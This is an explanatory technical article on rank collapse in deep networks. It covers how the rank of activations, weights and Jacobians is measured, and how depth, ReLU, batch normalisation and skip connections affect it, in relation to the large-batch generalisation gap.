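# Rank collapse in the hidden layers of deep networks and the generalisation gap

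## What are the rank of a hidden layer and the generalisation gap?

Rank collapse occurs when the hidden layers of a deep neural network produce nearly the same pattern of numbers for very different inputs, losing most of what distinguished them. The generalisation gap, in one common sense of the phrase, is the accuracy on new data that a network loses when it is trained on large groups of examples at a time. In *A New Perspective for Understanding Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Networks*, Oyedotun, Papadopoulos and Aouada (2022) proposed that the two are linked because large groups of training examples push more of the hidden layers' singular values close to zero, which hampers training. Judging this proposal requires care with definitions, since researchers in this area measure the rank of different matrices with different formulas and often use the same names for them.

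### Layers, weights and training

A layered network turns a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, into another list, such as a score for each possible label. It does so in stages called layers. Each layer contains a number of units. A unit multiplies every number arriving from the layer below by a weight of its own, adds up the results and passes the sum through an activation function, a simple fixed rule. The most common rule, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. If $W$ is the table of a layer's weights, with one row per unit, $h$ the list of numbers coming in and $\varphi$ the activation function, the layer computes

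$$h_{\text{new}} = \varphi(W h).$$

The layers between the input and the final output are the hidden layers. If $\varphi$ returns its input unchanged, the whole network is linear. Theorists often study linear networks because the algebra is much easier, and Oyedotun and colleagues use them in their formal analysis.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network's answers are wrong. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent. At each step it picks a sample of the training data, the training batch, works out for each example in which direction the weights should move to reduce the loss, averages those directions and takes a small step:

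$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \nabla \ell_i(w).$$

Here $w$ stands for all the weights, $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$, $\eta$ for the learning rate (the size of the step) and $B$ for the batch size. Larger batches give a less noisy estimate of the best direction, and engineers want them because they divide well across many processors. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual range as 32 to 512 examples. Many training recipes add weight decay, which discourages very large weights by shrinking every weight slightly towards zero at each step.

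### From a batch of inputs to singular values

In this example, a layer of three units receives two numbers. The table gives each unit's output after ReLU for the inputs (2, 1) and (2, −1).

| | Input (2, 1) | Input (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, weights (1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Unit 2, weights (1, −1) | 1 | 3 |
| Unit 3, weights (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Unit 3 computes −2 for both inputs, and ReLU turns that into zero. The six numbers form the activation matrix of this layer, with one row per unit and one column per input. Some authors use one row per input instead, but swapping a matrix's rows and columns doesn't change its singular values, so the choice doesn't affect anything that follows. Convolutional layers, which scan an image with small filters, output a four-way array for each batch, with dimensions for height, width, channel and input. Oyedotun and colleagues compute singular values from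 this array with a generalised version of the method for matrices.

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks vectors along certain perpendicular directions. For an activation matrix, a direction is a unit-length vector of coefficients for combining the inputs' columns. Combining the two columns above with coefficients (0.71, 0.71) gives (2.83, 2.83, 0), which has length 4. Combining them with coefficients (0.71, −0.71) gives a vector of length 2. So the singular values are 4 and 2. Roughly, the 4 measures what the two inputs have in common inside this layer and the 2 measures how they differ.

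If unit 2 has the same weights as unit 1, the columns become (3, 3, 0) and (1, 1, 0). These point the same way, so the singular values are about 4.47 and exactly 0. This is a small example of rank collapse. *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks* (Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues, 2020) describes rank collapse in a full-sized network as a state in which the network maps all its inputs onto one line, so that the direction of the output no longer depends on the input.

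In a less drastic case, the original layer receives the inputs (2, 0.00001) and (2, −0.00001). The singular values are then 4 and 0.00002, so the layer still separates the two inputs, but only very slightly.

### Four ways to count

The rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values that are not exactly zero. The rank of an activation matrix cannot exceed the number of units or the number of inputs, so it depends partly on the size of the evaluation batch, which the researcher chooses and which can differ from the size of the training batch.

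Exact rank is unreliable when computed numerically. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks* that a little random noise gives almost any matrix full rank, and 32-bit arithmetic introduces rounding errors of about one part in ten million. Researchers therefore use substitutes for exact rank.

Near-rank loss, the central quantity in the 2022 proposal, means that some singular values are tiny but not zero. Oyedotun and colleagues count the singular values below a fixed threshold (0.0001 in their main experiments) and add up the counts over all layers. Unlike the other measures, this one rises as near-rank loss increases.

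Effective rank comes from signal processing, where Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, wanted a version of rank that could take fractional values. It scales the singular values $\sigma_k$ so that they sum to one, and then takes the exponential of their entropy, a measure of how evenly they share the total:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

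If five singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is 5. If one is much larger than all the others, the effective rank falls towards 1.

Stable rank divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest squared singular value:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_{1}^2}.$$

Stable rank squares the singular values, so it gives small ones even less weight than effective rank does. Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers (2022) note in *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* that stable rank never exceeds effective rank, which never exceeds rank. Across 679 real networks, from brain wiring to social ties, they found that the exact rank was often comparable to the size of the network, while the stable rank was mostly below a tenth of it.

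The table applies all four measures to a few short lists of singular values.

| Singular values | Rank | Number below 0.0001 | Effective rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10; 1; 0.1; 0.00005 | 4 | 1 | 1.42 | 1.01 |
| the same, times 10 | 4 | 0 | 1.42 | 1.01 |
| the same, divided by 2,000 | 4 | 2 | 1.42 | 1.01 |
| 1; 1; 1; 0.00005 | 4 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10,000; 1; 1; 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

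In the top row, the measures already disagree almost as much as they can. The exact rank is full. By the threshold count, one of the four directions has nearly vanished, and by stable rank, only one effectively remains. The effective rank of 1.42 is slightly higher than the stable rank because it still gives the second singular value some weight.

The next two rows hold the same matrix in different units. Multiplying every activation by 10 makes the near-rank loss vanish, and dividing by 2,000 doubles it, but the effective and stable ranks do not change. A count with a fixed threshold therefore depends on the overall size of the activations as well as the relative sizes of the singular values, so two networks whose activations differ only in scale can get different counts. Setting the threshold relative to the largest singular value, as Feng and colleagues do, avoids this. Daneshmand and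 colleagues used a standard routine that does the same, ignoring anything smaller than the largest singular value times the width of the layer times 0.0000001. For a layer of 128 units, the width in one of their experiments, the cut-off for the top row is 0.000128 and the rank is 3.

The bottom two rows matter most for the 2022 proposal. The list 1; 1; 1; 0.00005 shows near-rank loss but is far from rank collapse, since three directions remain equally strong. With 10,000; 1; 1; 1 the collapse is almost complete, yet the threshold count is zero. So a study that finds low stable rank has not shown near-rank loss, or vice versa.

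Longer lists of singular values behave the same way. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, consider a matrix whose singular values halve at each step: 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. With twenty of them, the rank is 20, but six of the values are below 0.0001, the effective rank is about 4 and the stable rank is about 1.33. Stable rank is useful for checking whether one direction dominates, and effective rank for estimating how many directions contribute meaningfully. Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, report both for that reason. They count a layer as destructively collapsed only if, at the end of training, its stable rank is at most 1.05 and its effective rank is at most 1.5. A layer with the singular values in the top row of the table would meet both conditions, even though its exact rank is 4.

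The terms for these measures are also inconsistent. *Sampling from large matrices* introduced stable rank under the name "numerical rank", but Feng and colleagues use "numerical rank" for the number of singular values above a relative threshold. Ipsen and Saibaba note that some authors also call stable rank "effective rank". Reported values can differ in scale even when the formula is the same, because some authors divide effective rank by its largest possible value and report a fraction. It is therefore safer to identify a measure by its formula than by its name.

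### Four matrices

Researchers report the rank of at least four different objects, and the word "rank" on its own does not distinguish them.

Activation matrices are the objects in the examples so far. Their size depends on the evaluation batch.

Weight matrices are the tables $W$ themselves. Their size depends only on the number of units in the adjoining layers, and Oyedotun and colleagues stress that it doesn't change with the batch size. For example, *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026), a study of the optimiser Muon, tracks the effective rank of weights layer by layer. Some theory treats low rank in weights as good, which is nearly the opposite of the worry about activations. Ipsen and Saibaba cite a bound on a network's error on new data that gets smaller as the stable ranks of its weight matrices fall.

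The unembedding matrix is the last weight matrix of a language model. It turns the final hidden state into a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. Much of the recent work on rank in language models concerns this matrix, partly because researchers can compare it across architectures.

The input-output Jacobian is the table of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. It describes how the output changes when a given input changes very slightly, so each input has its own Jacobian. Feng and colleagues report that computing the full Jacobian for parts of ResNet-50, a standard image network, takes over 150 gigabytes of graphics memory and several days for a single input, so they worked with small blocks of it. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) uses two notions of the rank of a whole function. The first is the largest Jacobian rank over all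 inputs. The second, the "bottleneck rank", is the smallest number of dimensions through which the function can be squeezed without changing it.

These ranks need not rise and fall together, as a very small network shows. Let the input be a single number $x$, and let two ReLU units have weights 1 and −1. The weight matrix has one column, so its rank is 1. The Jacobian also has rank 1 at every input except zero, where the derivative does not exist. Yet the inputs 1 and −1 produce the outputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the activation matrix made of these two columns has rank 2. Feng and colleagues prove that Jacobian rank limits the intrinsic dimension of the outputs, meaning the number of coordinates needed to locate a point among them. Here the outputs form a bent line, which has intrinsic dimension 1. Its two parts point in different directions, so the activation matrix can have rank 2.

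The activation matrix can also have a lower rank than the weight matrix and the Jacobian. If the three-unit layer from the earlier example receives the inputs (2, 1) and (4, 2), its outputs (3, 1, 0) and (6, 2, 0) are parallel, so the activation matrix has rank 1. The weight matrix has rank 2, as does the Jacobian at each input.

In linear networks, the product of two matrices never has a higher exact rank than either of them, but it can have a higher stable rank. Suppose a layer's activations have singular values 10 and 1, and the next layer's weights shrink the strong direction by a factor of ten and leave the weak one unchanged. Each matrix has a stable rank of 1.01, but their product has a stable rank of 2. Ipsen and Saibaba prove that multiplying by a full-rank matrix can raise the stable rank to its maximum or lower it to its minimum. Low stable rank in the weights is therefore weak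 evidence about the activations, even without an activation function in between.

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small language models under varied settings and computed the effective rank of each model's unembedding matrix and of its final-layer activations at the last token of each input sequence. The two ranks had little correlation. The activations had much higher effective rank, which varied much less from model to model. They argue that the training objective shapes the unembedding matrix directly, whereas the activations result from many layers of transformation, so there was never a strong reason to expect the ranks to match. They conclude that researchers should not treat the two as interchangeable. The models had at most 75 million parameters outside the embeddings, but the reasoning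 does not obviously depend on size.

### Two generalisation gaps

A network generalises if it does well on data it did not train on. Researchers check this by holding back a test set and comparing errors. They use "generalisation gap" for two such comparisons.

The train-test difference is a single network's test error minus its training error, and it indicates how much of the network's success is confined to the examples it trained on. The large-batch generalisation gap compares two networks that differ only in the batch size used in training. It is the test error of the large-batch network minus that of the small-batch one.

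Keskar and colleagues give figures from which both gaps can be calculated. They trained one of their networks, a shallow convolutional network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, using batches of 256 and again using batches of a tenth of the training data. The small-batch version reached 99.56% accuracy on the training data and 49.58% on the test data, a train-test gap of about 50 points. The large-batch version reached 46.45% on the test data, a large-batch gap of about 3 points. Keskar and colleagues attributed the train-test gap to the choice of network and studied the large-batch gap instead.

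Recent papers use "generalisation gap" in both senses. *Tula* (2026), a paper on distributed training, uses it for the fall in test accuracy as batch size grows, and reports that the image network AlexNet drops from 82% at a batch size of 128 to 37% at 2,048. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), a chart shows "generalization gap" beside test accuracy for each optimiser setting, which fits the single-network sense. The same paper separately reports test accuracies of 85.78% at a batch size of 32 and 84.17% at 1,024, a large-batch gap of 1.6 points.

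Oyedotun and colleagues mean the large-batch gap. They set out to explain why test error rises with batch size when the architecture, starting weights and other settings stay the same. This gap should not be confused with the train-test difference, which can shrink as test error rises, as it did in one of their experiments. They trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. With batches of 128, its error was 0% on the training data and 7.74% on the test data. With batches of 8,192, its error was 5.81% on the training data and 10.45% on the test data. The large-batch gap is 2.7 points, but the train-test difference shrank from 7.7 points to 4.6 because training error rose more than test error.

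## Why does rank fall with depth in an untrained network?

Before training, a network's weights are random, usually drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero. How rank changes from layer to layer is then a question about random matrices, and for linear networks it has an exact answer.

### Products of random matrices

Take a linear network with $L$ layers of $n$ units each. If the matrix $X$ holds a batch of inputs, one per column, the activation matrix of the last layer is

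$$H_L = W_L W_{L-1}\cdots W_1 X.$$

The exact rank of the activation matrix need not fall with depth. A square Gaussian matrix has full rank with probability one, because a lower rank would require its determinant to be exactly zero, and a continuous random variable has zero probability of taking any one exact value. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so a product of any number of these matrices also has full rank. If the $n$ inputs in the batch are linearly independent, the activation matrix therefore has rank $n$ at every depth.

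The singular values drift apart, though. After many layers, the $i$-th singular value of the weight product behaves like $e^{L\mu_i}$. For weights with variance one, the growth rate is

$$\mu_i = \frac12\left[\ln 2 + \psi\!\left(\frac{n-i+1}{2}\right)\right],$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to $\ln z$ for large $z$. Mathematicians call these rates Lyapunov exponents. Forrester (2012), in *Lyapunov exponents for products of complex Gaussian random matrices*, credits the formula to Newman and derives its counterpart for matrices with complex entries.

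The rates differ because each successive direction has fewer free coordinates in which to grow. Multiplying a vector of length one by a Gaussian matrix gives a vector of $n$ independent Gaussian numbers, whatever the original vector's direction. Each layer therefore multiplies the length by a random factor with the same distribution, and over many layers the average logarithm of that factor settles at $\mu_1$. In the parallelogram between two vectors, the first side grows in the same way, but the second adds area only through its component perpendicular to the first. That component has only $n-1$ free coordinates, so it grows a little more slowly. The $i$-th direction has $n-i+1$ free coordinates, and the last has only one, a Gaussian number that is often close to zero. These differences compound because they recur at every layer.

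### A network 32 units wide

*On the largest Lyapunov exponent for products of Gaussian matrices* (2013) gives the approximation $\psi(z) \approx \ln z - 1/(2z) - 1/(12z^2)$, which is accurate enough to check most of the rates by hand. The rates for a width of 32 are as follows.

| Singular value | Growth rate per layer | Factor lost per layer against the largest | Layers to fall tenfold behind the largest |
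|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.717 | – | – |
| 2nd | 1.701 | 1.02 | 140 |
| 16th | 1.387 | 1.39 | 7 |
| 31st | 0.058 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| 32nd | −0.635 | 10.5 | 1 |

Relative to the largest singular value, the smallest shrinks by about a factor of ten per layer, while the second largest takes 61 layers to shrink by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7). For other widths $n$, this second decay takes roughly $2n$ layers.

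The near-rank therefore starts to fall early in the network. Practitioners usually divide the variance of the weights in a linear network by the width, which keeps the typical length of the activations constant. With that scaling and the fixed threshold of 0.0001, the formula puts the smallest of the 32 singular values below the threshold by layer 4, about 6 of them by layer 10 and about 23 by layer 50. If the weights keep a variance of one, the smallest takes about 15 layers to fall below the threshold, although the ratios between the singular values are the same. These long-run rates also understate the spread in the first few layers, since the largest singular value of a single 32 by 32 Gaussian matrix is typically around a hundred times the smallest.

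Collapse to one direction takes much longer. Forrester's (2015) *Asymptotics of finite system Lyapunov exponents for some random matrix ensembles* calculates how much the rates vary between random products of finite length. At width 32 and 61 layers, the gap between the first two singular values varies by more than its average, so a single network can be far from the figure in the table.

A second calculation covers networks that are much wider than they are deep. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, found that the largest squared singular value of the weight product grows as about $eL$ when the average squared singular value is one. The squared singular values then sum to $n$, and dividing this sum by the largest gives a stable rank of about $n/(eL)$. A linear network with 1,000 units per layer and 50 layers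 would have a stable rank of about 7, which would approach 1 only at a depth of several hundred layers. In both calculations, the depth needed for collapse is proportional to the width.

Daneshmand and colleagues fed Gaussian inputs through linear and ReLU networks of width 32 and found that the rank of the last hidden layer's activation matrix dropped quickly with depth. If they used the same relative cut-off as in their width-128 experiment, the formula implies that the rank starts to fall within about five layers, but that the second singular value takes roughly 770 layers to fall below the cut-off. Feng and colleagues ran Gaussian noise through a linear network of 50 layers with 1,000 units each, under three common weight initialisations. Both the numerical rank of the Jacobian and the number of dimensions in the activations fell steadily under all three. They describe the fall as exponential,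 which is true of each singular value relative to the largest. The number of singular values above a fixed relative cut-off should fall more slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to depth, as long as the network is much wider than it is deep.

### How ReLU makes inputs look alike

ReLU adds a second cause of collapse, which does not depend on the width. The cosine of the angle between two activation vectors measures how similar their directions are: it is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they point the same way. In a very wide ReLU layer with Gaussian weights, the cosine $c$ between two inputs determines the cosine between their outputs:

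$$c_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{\pi}\left[\sqrt{1-c^2} + c\,(\pi - \arccos c)\right].$$

Perpendicular inputs become partly aligned after one layer because ReLU never returns a negative number. A unit's outputs for two such inputs are independent, but both have a positive mean, $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so their average product is the square of that mean, $1/(2\pi)$. The average squared output is $1/2$, so the cosine is $1/\pi$, or about 0.32. Applying the formula again gives 0.49 after the second layer and 0.60 after the third.

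The next table uses the formula to show how these cosines affect an evaluation batch of 128 mutually perpendicular inputs of equal length in a very wide network. One singular value of the activation matrix grows, and the other 127 remain equal to one another.

| Layer | Cosine between inputs | Stable rank | Effective rank | Each other singular value, relative to the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
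| 0 | 0 | 128 | 128 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 3.1 | 120 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 2.0 | 114 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 108 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 1.15 | 83 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 60 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 1.004 | 14 | 0.005 |

Measurements agree with the first step. In *Transforming Rank*, Everett (2026) measured a stable rank of 3.09 for the outputs of a random ReLU layer 256 units wide, close to the predicted limit of $\pi$ for large batches. With tanh, an S-shaped activation function whose outputs average zero, the stable rank was 50.7.

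The two mechanisms affect the singular values differently. In the narrow linear network, near-rank loss appears within a few layers, and one direction dominates much later. In the very wide ReLU network, the stable rank is close to 1 by layer 10, but every singular value is still far above 0.0001 at layer 100. Effective rank lies between these two measures because the many small but equal directions still contribute to it. Real networks have finite width, so the matrix products also spread out the smaller singular values, and both mechanisms act together.

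The decline is also slower than exponential. At large depth $L$, the angle between the hidden representations of two inputs is about $3\pi/L$ radians, so doubling the depth only halves it.

### How a nonlinearity can raise exact rank

A linear layer can't raise the exact rank of an activation matrix, because any linear relation among the inputs also holds among the outputs. ReLU can break such a relation. Take the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), which lie in a plane and add up to zero, so the input matrix has rank 2. A ReLU layer with weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) produces these activations:

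| | Input (1, 0) | Input (0, 1) | Input (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The activation matrix has rank 3.

Random weights do the same if there are enough units. Becchetti, Russo and Skorupinski (2026), in *Dimension-Free Rank Lifting from Random Hyperplane Arrangements*, considered $m$ inputs in which every pair is separated by an angle between $\theta$ and $\pi-\theta$. They proved that a single random ReLU layer gives an activation matrix of exact rank $m$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once its width reaches

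$$n \ge \frac{C}{\theta}\max\left\{m, \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right\},$$

where $C$ is a fixed constant. The number of coordinates in each input makes no difference.

Their proof adds the units one at a time. As long as the activation matrix has rank below $m$, some linear relation among the inputs' activations holds for every unit so far. Each input splits the possible weight vectors into those that activate a unit on that input and those that don't. If the weight vector crosses the boundary for exactly one input in the relation, only that input's term changes its formula, so the relation cannot hold everywhere on both sides of the boundary. They use this to show that each new random unit breaks the relation with probability at least $\theta/(4\pi)$, and $m$ such breaks give full rank.

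Becchetti and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the smallest singular value. For ReLU, the bound requires a width that grows as $m/\theta^3$, up to logarithmic factors. When the angles are small, the lower bound on the square of this singular value shrinks roughly as $\theta^3$. They call this result "stable rank lifting", but it concerns the smallest singular value, not stable rank. In a deep ReLU network the angles shrink with depth but never reach zero, so a wide enough layer can keep its full exact rank while its activations get ever closer to lying along one line.

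### The rank that cannot rise

Feng and colleagues prove that a different kind of rank, the largest Jacobian rank over all inputs, never rises with depth. The Jacobian here is that of the network up to a given layer. By the chain rule, it is the product of the individual layers' Jacobians, so each extra layer leaves its exact rank unchanged or lowers it. The intrinsic dimension of the layer's outputs also never rises with depth. A layer strictly lowers this dimension if, almost everywhere, its input can move in some direction without changing its output. ReLU has such directions wherever some of its inputs are negative.

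This is consistent with rank lifting. In the three-input example, ReLU folds a plane into a bent surface that still has intrinsic dimension 2, although the activation matrix has rank 3.

Feng and colleagues studied six image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Two were convolutional (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50), two were MLP-Mixers, which alternate dense layers over image patches and features, and two were transformers (Swin-T and ViT-T). They computed the Jacobian with respect to the central 16 by 16 pixel patch, which has 768 input values across three colour channels, and counted the singular values above a relative cut-off. This count fell consistently from layer to layer in all six networks.

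They then measured how many dimensions of the final features matter for classification by finding the smallest number of principal components (the directions in which the features vary most) that preserved 95% of the original accuracy. ResNet-50 needed 131 of its 2,048 dimensions, and Swin-T needed 344 of 768. Some class scores were also nearly redundant. In ResNet-50, replacing the "hamster" score with a fixed weighted sum of other classes' scores, in which "broccoli" had the largest weight, lowered accuracy on that class only from 48.6% to 48.5%.

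These measurements only partly support the theory. The theorem is about exact rank, while the experiments count singular values above a relative cut-off, and that count can rise even when the exact rank does not. The steady fall is therefore an empirical finding that the theorem does not guarantee. But it can't show how much of the loss was present before training, because training also has a low-rank bias and the models contain skip connections and normalisation layers.

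### A claim that rank oscillates

Makwana (2025), in *Some Theoretical Results on Layerwise Effective Dimension Oscillations*, argues that the exact rank of the activation matrix in a random ReLU network of finite width falls and then partly recovers, over and over, as depth increases. For $m$ inputs, with $m$ well below the width, the expected rank at layer $\ell$ is supposedly

$$m\left[1-\left(1-\frac{2}{\pi}\right)^{\ell}\right]$$

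plus an exponentially small correction. Makwana places the peaks at depths of about 1.6, 4.7 and so on, with a height of about $0.79m$.

The formula doesn't support this. It gives a rank of 0 at layer 0, where the paper assumes that the inputs have rank $m$. The rank then rises steadily to $0.64m$, $0.87m$ and $0.95m$, with no peaks. The claimed peaks come from a sign error in differentiating the formula. The only oscillating term is exponentially small in $m$, too small to produce swings of this size. The paper reports no experiments.

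The result of Becchetti and colleagues also contradicts the formula. For well-separated inputs and a width far above $m$, the first layer almost surely has rank $m$, not $0.64m$. There is therefore no good evidence yet that exact rank oscillates in random ReLU networks.

### Dynamical isometry

Orthogonal weights prevent the singular values from spreading in a linear network. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without stretching them, so all its singular values equal 1, and so do those of any product of orthogonal matrices. A linear network with orthogonal weights therefore preserves the singular values of its input batch at every layer. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, introduced random orthogonal starting weights for this purpose and showed that they make the learning time of deep linear networks independent of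 depth, while scaled Gaussian weights do not.

Dynamical isometry is the condition that every singular value of the input-output Jacobian stays close to 1. It is stricter than the usual rule for choosing starting weights, which sets only the average squared singular value to 1 so that gradients neither vanish nor explode. Pennington and colleagues derived the full distribution of singular values for very wide random networks and found that the spread can grow with depth even when this average is 1. With Gaussian weights, the largest squared singular value grows in proportion to the depth $L$, as about $eL$ in a linear network and about $2eL$ in a ReLU network.

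ReLU networks can't achieve isometry even with orthogonal weights. The derivative of ReLU is zero for about half the units at any input, so about half of each layer's singular values are zero regardless of the weights, and the weights must stretch the remaining directions to keep the average at 1. S-shaped activation functions can achieve isometry, but only with orthogonal weights. One example in the paper is hard tanh, which leaves numbers between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips the rest. If a fraction $p$ of the units are in the unclipped range, the largest singular value starts to grow only beyond a depth of about $p/(1-p)$. This is 99 layers when $p$ is 0.99, but the network is then almost linear.

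Even a perfectly isometric Jacobian preserves only small changes to a single input, and different inputs can still become more alike with depth. The absolute-value function has a derivative of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so with orthogonal weights every singular value of the Jacobian is exactly 1. Yet its outputs are never negative, and the cosine between the outputs of two perpendicular inputs is already $2/\pi$, or 0.64, after one wide Gaussian layer. Everett measured a stable rank of 1.56 for such a layer, half that of ReLU. Everett also notes that the weights and activations must meet the conditions for isometry throughout training, which is hard to arrange, so most deep networks rely on normalisation layers and skip connections instead.

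## What do normalisation and skip connections do to rank?

Normalisation layers rescale the activations, and skip connections add a layer's input to its output. Both are usually explained as ways to stop activations and gradients from growing or shrinking out of control, but they also change how quickly rank falls with depth.

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation divides each unit's row of the activation matrix by the row's root mean square, so that every unit has an average squared activation of 1 over the training batch. The standard version subtracts the row's mean first. Daneshmand and colleagues omit that step because the rows of their random linear networks already average about zero, and they found that an image network trained just as well without it.

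Suppose two units respond to two inputs with the rows (10, 10) and (0.1, −0.1). The singular values are 14.1 and 0.14, and only the second unit distinguishes the inputs. Normalising the rows gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose singular values are equal. If the rows are instead (10.1, 9.9) and (9.9, 10.1), the singular values are 20 and 0.2, and normalisation turns them into 2 and 0.02. The weak direction is still a hundred times weaker than the strong one, because both units contribute to it equally and rescaling them individually can't strengthen it relative to the strong one. Whitening, which also removes the correlations between units, would make all the singular values equal, but it takes far more computation.

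Daneshmand and colleagues asked how much rank this cheaper operation preserves in a linear network of width $n$ with layers

$$H_{\ell+1} = \text{BN}(H_\ell + \gamma W_\ell H_\ell),$$

where BN is batch normalisation and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the random weights against the skip connection. They measure the soft rank of the activation matrix, which is the number of singular values with $\sigma_k^2/m \ge \tau$ for a batch of $m$ inputs. After normalisation these squares average exactly 1, so $\tau = 0.5$ counts the directions with at least half the average strength. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the average soft rank over all layers of an infinitely deep network:

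$$\text{average soft rank} \ge (1-\tau)^2\sqrt{(1-a)\,n}.$$

The theorem requires an input batch of full rank, a small enough $\gamma$, and independent, bounded weights with a distribution symmetric around zero. It also assumes that the activations settle into a single long-run distribution as depth grows. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that the constant $a$, which depends on that distribution, is below 1. Their evidence that $a$ doesn't grow with width comes only from simulations, in which it was below 0.9 for all widths above 10.

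Without batch normalisation the bound could not hold, because one direction would eventually dominate. Even so, at a width of 1,024 and $\tau = 0.5$, it guarantees only between 2.5 and 8 strong directions, depending on $a$, and allows the other thousand or so to be close to zero. Batch normalisation therefore provably prevents rank collapse in these networks, but the theorem does not rule out extensive near-rank loss, the subject of the 2022 proposal.

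Daneshmand and colleagues ran Gaussian inputs through a million layers at widths $n$ from 8 to 256, and the average soft rank grew as $\sqrt{n}$, consistent with the theorem. It did so even in networks without skip connections, which the theorem doesn't cover. In the networks of width 32 whose rank collapsed without normalisation, adding normalisation kept the rank of the last hidden layer above $\sqrt{32}$, about 5.7, with both linear and ReLU units.

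### The symmetry behind the theorem

The proof uses the correlation between each pair of units, which is the average product of their normalised activations over the batch and lies between −1 and 1. Because the weight distribution is symmetric, flipping the signs of some units and the matching weights gives an equally likely network. The correlation between any two units must therefore average to zero over the layers in the long run.

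The activation matrix has rank at least 2. If it collapsed to rank one, all its rows would be parallel and equally long, so every correlation would be 1 or −1. A linear layer can't raise the rank, and with a small $\gamma$ a single layer can't change a correlation enough to flip its sign. Each correlation would therefore keep the same value in every later layer, which contradicts an average of zero.

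The proof gets from 2 to $\sqrt{n}$ by using the sum $S$ of all the squared correlations. The quantity $n^2/S$ is never larger than the exact rank, so a small $S$ guarantees a high rank. Daneshmand and colleagues calculated how much one more random layer changes $S$ on average. This change must be zero in the long-run distribution, which is possible only if $S$ averages at most about $n^{3/2}$. Dividing $n^2$ by $n^{3/2}$ gives $\sqrt{n}$.

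With Gaussian weights, batch normalisation makes gradients grow exponentially with depth. Meterez, Immer and colleagues (2023) give an intuitive reason in *Towards Training Without Depth Limits*. A batch with a repeated input stays rank-deficient at every layer, but if one copy changes slightly, the deep layers push the two apart until they are perpendicular. A tiny change in the input causes a large change in the output, so the gradient is large. They prove that random orthogonal weights avoid this problem in linear networks when the batch size equals the width and the inputs are linearly independent. The gradients then stay bounded at any depth, and the activation matrix approaches an orthogonal matrix, with all its singular values equal.

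### Skip connections without normalisation

Daneshmand and colleagues contrast their theorem with a lemma about the same linear network without normalisation, $H_{\ell+1} = H_\ell + \gamma W_\ell H_\ell$. For Gaussian weights and any fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the product of the layers, divided by its overall size, converges to a rank-one matrix as depth grows. The skip connection changes each factor from $W_\ell$ to $I + \gamma W_\ell$, but the network is still a product of independent random matrices. They note that shrinking $\gamma$ with depth can avoid the collapse, and cite earlier work that made $\gamma$ proportional to $1/L$.

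The lemma doesn't give the speed of collapse, but the growth rates are easy to approximate for a weak branch. Let $\gamma = \beta/\sqrt{n}$, so that $\beta$ is the branch strength under the usual weight scaling. For small $\beta$, the $i$-th singular value grows at a rate of about $\beta^2(n-2i)/(2n)$ per layer. The smallest therefore falls behind the largest by a factor of $e$ every $1/\beta^2$ layers, while the second largest takes $n/\beta^2$ layers. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a width of 256, that is 100 layers for the smallest and 25,600 for the second largest. So skip connections alone don't prevent collapse to one direction, but they postpone it far beyond any practical depth, although the small singular values shrink relative to the largest much earlier.

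Shrinking the branch as $1/L$ is also stricter than necessary. In a deep network with weak branches, the spread of the singular values depends on branch strength $\beta$ and depth $L$ only through $\beta\sqrt{L}$, so setting $\beta = 1/\sqrt{L}$ keeps the spread about the same at any depth.

### How the skip path preserves the Jacobian's rank

Everett studied the feedforward blocks of a transformer, the architecture behind language models. Each block has a branch that multiplies the input by a weight matrix, applies an activation function and multiplies by a second matrix. The block scales the branch's output by $\beta$ and adds it to a running vector that passes from block to block. It uses RMSNorm, which divides each input's vector by its root mean square and, unlike batch normalisation, does not use statistics from other inputs. The main measure is the effective rank of the input-output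 Jacobian at a random Gaussian input before training, which does not depend on batch size.

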